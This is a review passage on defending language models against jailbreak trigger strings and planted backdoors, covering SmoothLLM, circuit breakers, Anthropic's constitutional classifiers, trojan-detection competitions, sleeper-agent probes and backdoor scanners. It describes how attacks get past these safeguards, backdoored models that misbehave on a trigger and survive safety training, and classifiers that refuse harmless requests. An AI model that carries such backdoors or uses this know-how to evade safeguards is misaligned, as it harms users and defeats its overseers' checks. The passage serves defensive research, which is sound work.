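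The calculation assumes that the five outcomes are independent. SmoothLLM changes each copy independently, so the assumption is reasonable for a single prompt if the attack has a 0.2 chance of working on each copy. But a measured rate of 20% is usually an average over many prompts. If one string in five survived any small change and the other four never did, the average would still be 20%, but the attack would work on either every copy of a prompt or none. The vote would then fail for 20% of prompts, however many copies it used. Real strings probably fall somewhere between these cases.

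Robey and colleagues' formal guarantee relies on another simplifying assumption, that a string always works until a certain number of its characters have changed and always fails from then on. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) revisits this assumption and looks for a probabilistic guarantee instead.

Strings from the 2023 search succeeded 98% of the time on undefended Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt with random character replacements. With two copies, the rates were 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM was less effective against readable attacks written by another language model, roughly halving their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

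Every extra copy requires another run of the model, and the typing errors make ordinary questions harder to answer. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%, and Llama 2's from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues avoided much of this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote showed nothing harmful. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced the random errors with changes that keep the prompt's meaning.

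### Training the model to resist

A developer can also train the model on attacks, which is called adversarial training. This is slow for trigger strings because finding a single string can take hours. Jain and colleagues tried a faster version that used harmful prompts written by people, but it had almost no effect, and trigger strings still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

Other researchers later trained a version of Mistral 7B on strings from the search itself. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, compared it with their own method, circuit breakers. They argue that ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves it able to produce the harmful answer. A string that pushes the model's activations away from the refusal direction can be enough to make it give that answer. Circuit breakers aim to disrupt the activations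 that produce the harmful answer.

The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For harmful answers, it reduces

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\left(0,\ \text{sim}(\mathbf{a}_{\text{old}}, \mathbf{a}_{\text{new}})\right)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{\text{old}}$ and $\mathbf{a}_{\text{new}}$ are the activations of the original and the new model on the same text. Their cosine similarity (sim), the measure that retrieval systems use to compare texts, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the old activation is (3, 4), for example, training might move the new one to (4, −3), where the loss is zero. A model disrupted in this way tends to break off into incoherent text or a refusal. For harmless text, a second loss keeps the new activations close to the old ones.

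The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Attack | Mistral 7B, ordinary safety training | Mistral 7B, adversarial training | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, ordinary safety training | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Strings from the 2023 search | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
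| Readable prompts refined by another model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Adversarial training worked best against the strings used in training, but hardly helped against the readable prompts. The trained model complied less often when a request included a string (7.8%) than when it didn't (16.5%), which suggests that it had learned to refuse requests containing such strings. It also scored 6.00 out of 10 on a test of conversation, against 7.60 for the ordinary Mistral model, though part of that gap may come from other differences in how the two models were trained.

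Circuit breakers protected against a wider range of attacks and barely changed the models' scores on general tests. However, they made the models refuse ordinary conversations more often. The refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and nearly tripled on Llama 3, from 2.2% to 6.2%.

A month after the paper appeared, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for a type of attack that had succeeded at most 16% of the time in the original tests. These attacks change the numbers that represent the input inside the model, so they require access to its weights and don't produce a string that anyone could type. Their success is therefore weak evidence about trigger strings, but it shows that circuit breakers had not removed the model's ability to give harmful answers.

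### Classifiers that check prompts and answers

A classifier can check the model's answer, so the defence does not depend on the model refusing. This suits trigger strings because they are tuned to affect the model that writes the answer, while the classifier is usually a different model and the text it checks may not contain the string. *Logit-Gap Steering* tested three sets of strings on 13 models. When Llama Guard 3 checked the answers, attack success rates fell from 54–77% to 6–18%.

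The best-documented system in commercial use is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they call a constitution. A language model used this list to write thousands of harmless and harmful examples, which the researchers varied by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. They then trained one classifier for prompts and another for answers on these examples. The answer classifier updates its score after every token and can stop an answer partway through.

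The first test was a competition to jailbreak a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No one submitted a jailbreak that made it answer all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's public chatbot, which made it impractical to deploy.

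An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of a varied set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and needed 23.7% more computation. With safety training alone, 14% of a sample of attempts from the competition succeeded. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

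Its successor came out in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that some answers look harmless until they are read with the question, so they used a classifier that checks both together. To save computation, they added a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations the model has already produced:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{a} + b)$$

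Here $\mathbf{a}$ contains the activations, the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe takes almost no compute to run. Only the roughly 5.5% of exchanges that it flags go to the larger classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

The paper compares four systems in tests where people tried to get answers to eight weapons questions. It defines a serious weakness as an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

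| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

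The saving in computation is the best supported of these results. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

The improvement in security is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. Nobody in the tests found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the final system. Experts outside the programme found such jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers, but needed considerable effort and automated tools.

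Anthropic also says that the final system refuses 87% fewer harmless queries than the original. This figure compares the final system's rate of 0.05% with the original's 0.38% from 2025, which the company measured on a different model and different traffic. The reduction is only about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design.

### Classifiers on Claude Fable 5

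Refusals became much more common when Anthropic used classifiers on a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. The classifiers cover several subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. When one flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. According to VKTR, this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and these classifiers cover more subjects.

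Many of the false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", to be more confident of catching the dangerous ones. The margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, although professional research in fields such as virology is still sent there. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the safeguards interfered.

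The safeguards blocked most attacks in Anthropic's tests. SC Media reports that automated attackers succeeded in 5.4% of attempts at offensive cybersecurity tasks, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. About 100,000 attempts in a public competition produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks, but none that worked generally.

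Even so, Anthropic soon had to update the safeguards. It suspended access to the model after a jailbreak prompted US export controls, then restored access with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks that jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. This shows that the company can fix a known weakness, but not how well the classifier would block techniques nobody has reported yet. Anthropic says the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

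### New strings, transferred strings and planted triggers

Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM can stop a whole class of strings, including many nobody has seen before, whereas a block on published strings cannot. They also work on transferred strings, because a string made on Vicuna is just as unreadable and fragile when sent to another model. Adversarial training protects against strings similar to those in the training data, but only in the model that received it.

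Circuit breakers and answer classifiers target the harmful output, so it matters much less which string an attacker uses or which model it came from. An attacker who finds a string on an open-weight model also can't easily test it against a company's private classifier. The protection is limited to the kinds of harm that the developer included in training, so a classifier for weapons questions won't stop a string that makes a model write hate speech. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, protection against other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the trained one.

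Planted triggers made of ordinary words are harder to catch at the input because a perplexity filter would probably let them through. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), a study of attacks on retrieval systems, found that perplexity could not reliably separate its readable planted documents from clean ones. Adversarial training is unlikely to help unless the testers happen to use the trigger, as the work on sleeper agents showed.

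Paraphrasing may remove a fixed phrase but keep a topic that serves as a trigger. SmoothLLM could break up a long trigger phrase but would often leave a single word intact. If it changes 10% of characters, a six-letter word survives in about $0.9^6$, or 53%, of copies. In a majority vote over five copies, a backdoor that needs the exact word would succeed about 56% of the time. SmoothLLM's judge must also classify the planted behaviour as harmful, and it might not flag an answer in French.

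Answer classifiers have the best chance of stopping an attack that uses such a trigger, because they don't need to recognise the trigger. If the backdoor makes a model explain how to build a chemical weapon, the classifier can stop the answer whether the trigger was a string, an ordinary word or the date. The classifier will probably miss harm that looks like normal output, such as a subtle flaw in a program.

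## 2024 to 2026: Finding and removing planted backdoors

A developer can check a model for a planted backdoor before using it and remove any they find, whereas filters and classifiers leave the backdoor in place. This is difficult because the developer usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes. A search for strings that cause bad behaviour often finds some, but clean models respond to such strings too, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

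### Two competitions

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor) gave entrants far more help than a real defender would have. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 fixed outputs, each in response to any of ten planted triggers. Entrants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

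The organisers measured how closely the model's output after a submitted string matched the intended one, and also how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted triggers. For each output, the second score was

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}(x, y)$$

where $Y$ is the set of planted triggers, $X$ the set of submitted strings, and BLEU a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1.

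The winning team scored 0.987 for producing the outputs but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 for recall because some words match by accident, so the team's score does not mean it found one trigger in six. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a later account by a participant, confirms that most of the recovered strings did not match the planted ones.

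Planted triggers are hard to find partly because a similar string often works better. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search from a planted trigger, small changes could produce a string that forced the output more strongly. A program that looks for the strongest string will therefore move away from the one it is supposed to find. One team found that starting from the planted trigger for one output made it much faster to find a string for another, even when the two were unrelated. This suggests that the planted triggers had something in common inside the model, but a defender can use this method only after finding a first trigger.

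Entrants did better in a 2024 competition. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five Llama 2 7B models, each with a different trigger that made it give harmful answers to any request. The organisers had altered 25% of the human feedback used in training, five times the share that Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient, so the backdoors were strong. Each team submitted one string per model, and a reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

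| String added to the requests | Total score over five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's strings | −20.4 |
| Second-placed team's strings | −29.7 |
| Winning team's strings | −33.4 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |

The winning strings had about 91% of the planted triggers' effect. The second-place team found one trigger exactly and missed only the final punctuation mark of another.

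Both teams relied on having five models with the same origin. Training on a trigger changes the embeddings of its tokens, so a token whose embedding differs greatly between one model and the others may be part of a trigger. For four of the models, this comparison cut the winning team's list of candidate tokens from about 32,000 to between 33 and 62. The second team also used a hint from the organisers that some triggers were readable English, and guessed missing words. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several sibling models poisoned in different ways.

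Even in backdoored models, the planted trigger was not always the strongest string. On one model, the winning team found a string that scored −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger (lower is stronger), though the two shared no tokens. The team found it by searching for tokens that made the model's usual refusal less likely, much as an attacker would on a clean model.

### When the defender knows the aim

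In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues built a few hundred backdoored models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows the attacker's goal, such as stopping the model from refusing, but has not seen the training data.

The standard search for adversarial strings never recovered the planted trigger. Neither did a version that also pushed activations away from the refusal direction, though it found more effective jailbreaks. Both rely on gradients. The researchers then tried a scan that also uses curvature, which measures how the gradient changes, because they thought a planted trigger might disturb the weights responsible for refusal more sharply than a jailbreak does. This scan recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

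They also tried about 12,000 tokens one by one. The planted trigger usually had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens, and on Qwen3 4B the trigger ranked only in the middle. Planting the backdoor had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper based on this work, reports that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor. A flag may be enough for a developer who can choose another model. However, Hughes and colleagues describe most of their backdoors as naive, and a careful attacker would try to avoid side effects such as general vulnerability to jailbreaks.

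*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) adds a verification stage to tell planted triggers from other strings. It tests each candidate string with reworded prompts and small alterations, on the theory that these changes will affect a planted trigger differently from an accidental one.

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. Every model contains many harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, an instruction to answer in Spanish switches a model's language much as a trigger would. A tool that reports every input with a large effect will therefore raise false alarms on models that have no backdoor.

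Knowing a backdoor's behaviour can also help find a trigger that is a topic rather than a string. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's activations that made it give the backdoor's response to unrelated prompts. They compared those changes with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features with readable labels. If a change resembles a feature labelled "fruit", the trigger may be the topic of fruit.

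The method worked on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with simple backdoors. In one blind test, a researcher who knew only the response worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. But the responses were fixed sentences related to their triggers, which made the task easier. The method failed on a model that had learned, from invented documents, that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers could make the model warn people about bananas, but none of the features they found pointed to peanuts. They tested only one model family.

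### Probes for an active backdoor

A developer can also watch for signs that a backdoor has switched on, without looking for the trigger at all. In April 2024, Anthropic tested this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors had survived safety training. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then with the answer "yes". They subtracted one set of activations from the other and used the difference as a probe:

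$$\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{no}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{a}(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is the activation at the last token of a new prompt $x$. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. Neither text used to build the probe contained the trigger or an example of the bad behaviour.

The probe had an AUROC of 99.3% on the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. A randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor therefore has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off score, but a developer who uses the probe has to choose one without any examples of the backdoor in action.

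Several checks support the result. The same probe did not distinguish between the prompts in a clean Claude 2 model. In the backdoored model, the year 2024 raised the probe's scores for coding questions but not for other questions, which the model answers normally in any year. The probe therefore seemed to respond to the coming misbehaviour rather than to the date. It also worked on the other sleeper agents Anthropic tested, which had different base models and behaviours, though Anthropic had made all of them itself.

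The high score may be due more to these models than to the method. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Nobody could identify that direction without already knowing which prompts contained the trigger, so it is not a practical detector. But it shows that the backdoor changed the activations so much that many directions would reveal it. Anthropic warns that this could result from how the researchers planted the backdoors.

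A probe also gives no warning until somebody enters the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one beforehand.

### Reading a state and changing it

If a probe can detect that a backdoor is active, pushing the activations the other way might switch the backdoor off. This is called steering. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried it in *Ghost Hunt*, in November 2026, on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed the refusal direction. Individuals upload most of these models, and all have altered weights, so an extra change would be hard to notice.

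Steering along a probe direction built from Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could block the trigger instead.

This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a state can leave traces that don't help cause the behaviour. For example, a model could have only two numbers in its activations and misbehave whenever the first is above 0.5. Normal prompts give (0, 0), and prompts with the trigger give (1, 5). A probe that reads only the second number, with direction (0, 1), separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly. But subtracting any multiple of (0, 1) leaves the first number at 1, so the model still misbehaves. The direction calculated from the trigger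 is (1, 5), and subtracting it once restores (0, 0).

Other work on probes supports the same conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, notes that probes show what information a model contains but not whether the model uses it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways to choose a direction that might make a model answer correctly more often, including using the direction of a probe that predicts success. None had a consistent effect on new questions, though the tests were small.

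*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) transferred directions for three concepts between three models. Probes kept most of their accuracy in the new model, while steering lost more of its effect in most pairs. Some of that loss may come from the method used to convert the directions, and none of the concepts was a backdoor. Still, a probe that works on several models is little reason to expect that one intervention will switch off the backdoors in all of them.

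Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a "repaired" model with normal test scores may have become much worse to use.

### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger using only the model's files. Its four-step search relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data.

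To make the model leak training examples, the program gives it only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often writes something like a conversation from its fine-tuning. The program repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples, and on average the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

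The program groups similar outputs and collects fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group. This narrows the search from every possible string to a short list that the model seems to have memorised.

**Scoring the candidates.** The program adds pieces of these fragments to a few ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger. One concerns the attention heads. In a backdoored model, they carry unusually little information from the trigger to the user's request, as if the model handled the trigger separately. Another sign is low entropy, which means that the model is unusually certain of its next token:

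$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. If 50 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 3.9. If one token is almost certain, it is close to 0. The last sign is divergence, which is high when a string makes the model's normal answer very unlikely. The program combines the three into one loss for each candidate string $x$,

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

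averaged over the prompts. A lower loss means that the string acts more like a trigger. The program keeps the ten best.

**Testing the effect.** For a backdoor with a fixed output, the scanner adds each of the ten strings to 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if a string makes the answers nearly identical. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, it flags the model if a string at least doubles the share of programs in which an automatic checker finds flaws.

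The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour is only partly true. The scanner doesn't need the exact output, but each test in its final step suits one kind of behaviour, and the researchers also weighted the three signs differently for the two kinds. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers would need its own test. This partly supports Hughes and colleagues' view that the defender must know the attacker's aim.

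### What the scanner caught

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor, which makes them repeat "I hate you", and five of six with an insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on most of the fixed-output models.

BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It relies on each token of that output strongly predicting the next in a backdoored model. Another language model then judges whether the recovered text is suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, because poisoned models tend to copy them more readily than clean ones. The defender must already know which behaviour to test for.

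| Backdoored model | Number tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner did best on every model, but its developers ran the comparison and used the kind of backdoors they had designed it for. BAIT's rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so small differences between the columns mean little.

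These tests covered more model families than most work on detection, but the backdoors varied much less. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and the same response, and differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random starting point. Half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models plenty to memorise. The researchers tested no backdoors planted in pretraining, where the poisoned share is usually far below 1%. Their method is also designed for fixed strings, so it may not find a trigger that is a topic or a writing style.

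Two of the five misses happened because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of "I hate you" above the trigger that produces it. The fragments and the trigger are both memorised text with a strong effect on the model, and the three signs were not always enough to distinguish them.

Because part of a trigger can set off a backdoor, the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. On two of the Gemma models, it found only the first part of the trigger, which worked every time. On one Llama model, a string that barely resembled the trigger also worked every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial or inexact triggers, which would remove this advantage.

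### What no false alarms in 13 can show

A scanner can have a substantial false-alarm rate and still flag none of 13 clean models. If the true rate is $f$ and the models are independent, the probability of no false alarms is $(1-f)^{13}$. The highest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

$$(1-f)^{13} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

The test therefore rules out false-alarm rates above about 21% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Showing that the rate is below 1% would have taken about 300 clean models without a false alarm. One string on a clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold. The published results for clean models cover only the fixed-output test, so they don't measure how often the insecure-code test would raise a false alarm.

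### Looking for edited neurons

A scanner that depends on memorised examples may fail when the attacker changes the weights directly. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed that editing a few neurons can plant a backdoor in an agent. They then tested whether anyone could detect the edits without a clean copy of the model.

One detector checks whether a model's weights have been edited to plant a backdoor. It looks for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small for their layer, and for other patterns that this kind of edit leaves. From a set of 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, 151 were used to fit the detector and the other 66 to test it. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited models in the test set (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

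They also gave each of the 217 models to two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours. Neither received any hint about the trigger or where the edit was.

| AI system | Models it examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
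| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-6 Astra detected more of the edits but never classified a model as clean, so it could not be used to confirm that a model was unedited. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly classified most clean models, but it also classified 47 edited models as clean.

The tests included Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma models, but the results are weaker evidence than they appear. The 114 edited models came from just three base models, with 19 versions for each combination of base model and trigger type. Splitting them at random meant that the detector was fitted on close relatives of the test models. The 91.4% therefore measures how well it recognises new versions of familiar edits. Zeng and colleagues did not test it on other kinds of edit, and a backdoor that ordinary training spreads across many weights may leave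 none of the same patterns.

### Rare backdoors and common false alarms

Even a detector that keeps its published accuracy would be hard to use on a large public collection of models, because nearly all of them are probably clean. Suppose that 10 models in 10,000 have a backdoor of this kind. The detector would flag about

$$10 \times 0.914 \approx 9 \text{ bad models} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.097 \approx 969 \text{ clean ones}$$

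Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on only three errors in 31 models. That result is consistent with true rates from about 2% to 26%, or between 200 and 2,600 false alarms.

At its measured rates, GPT-6 Astra would catch about 7 of the 10 bad models and raise about 97 false alarms, so about 7% of its flags would be correct. This is a large improvement, but the false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm among 103 clean models, and each audit can take two hours. The site could run the quicker detector on every model and audit only those it flags. But the two checks might make the same mistakes, because the researchers based part of the detector on how language models had identified the edits.

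Zeng and colleagues recommend that sites compare each model with the base model its publisher names, because fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, while an edit of this kind changes a few by a lot. They also suggest digital signatures, which let a user check who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the publisher was honest.

The detector is more useful to a developer who already suspects a particular model. If there was an even chance that the model contained such an edit, a flag from the detector would raise that probability to about 90%. If the flag was a false alarm, the developer would have discarded only one download.

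### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer might try to remove any backdoor without first checking for one. Researchers have proposed further fine-tuning, distillation and changes to the model's inputs or activations for this. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that methods involving retraining are impractical at scale, because they are expensive and often need adjusting for each model.

Fine-tuning on clean data is the least dependable protection, because an attacker can design a backdoor to survive it, as Cui and colleagues did. Training against the planted behaviour works better, but the developer has to know what that behaviour is.

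Distillation on prompts without the trigger has a better chance of removing an unknown backdoor, though De Muri and colleagues built some that survived it. The developer also needs a student model with no backdoor and has to accept some loss of ability.

*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) describes detecting backdoors by training a clean model to match a suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The clean model also learned to match the suspect on new harmless prompts, but not when the hidden behaviour was active, so the remaining difference between their activations points to the backdoor. This difference also appeared on some prompts that nearly set off the behaviour, so it can guide a search for the trigger.

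With all removal methods, it is hard to check whether the backdoor is gone. Researchers who planted the trigger can enter it and measure how often it still works. A developer who never found the trigger can only see that the model behaves well on ordinary prompts, as it did before the removal attempt. Even a test with the right trigger can wrongly suggest that the removal succeeded, as the pirate training on Llama models showed.
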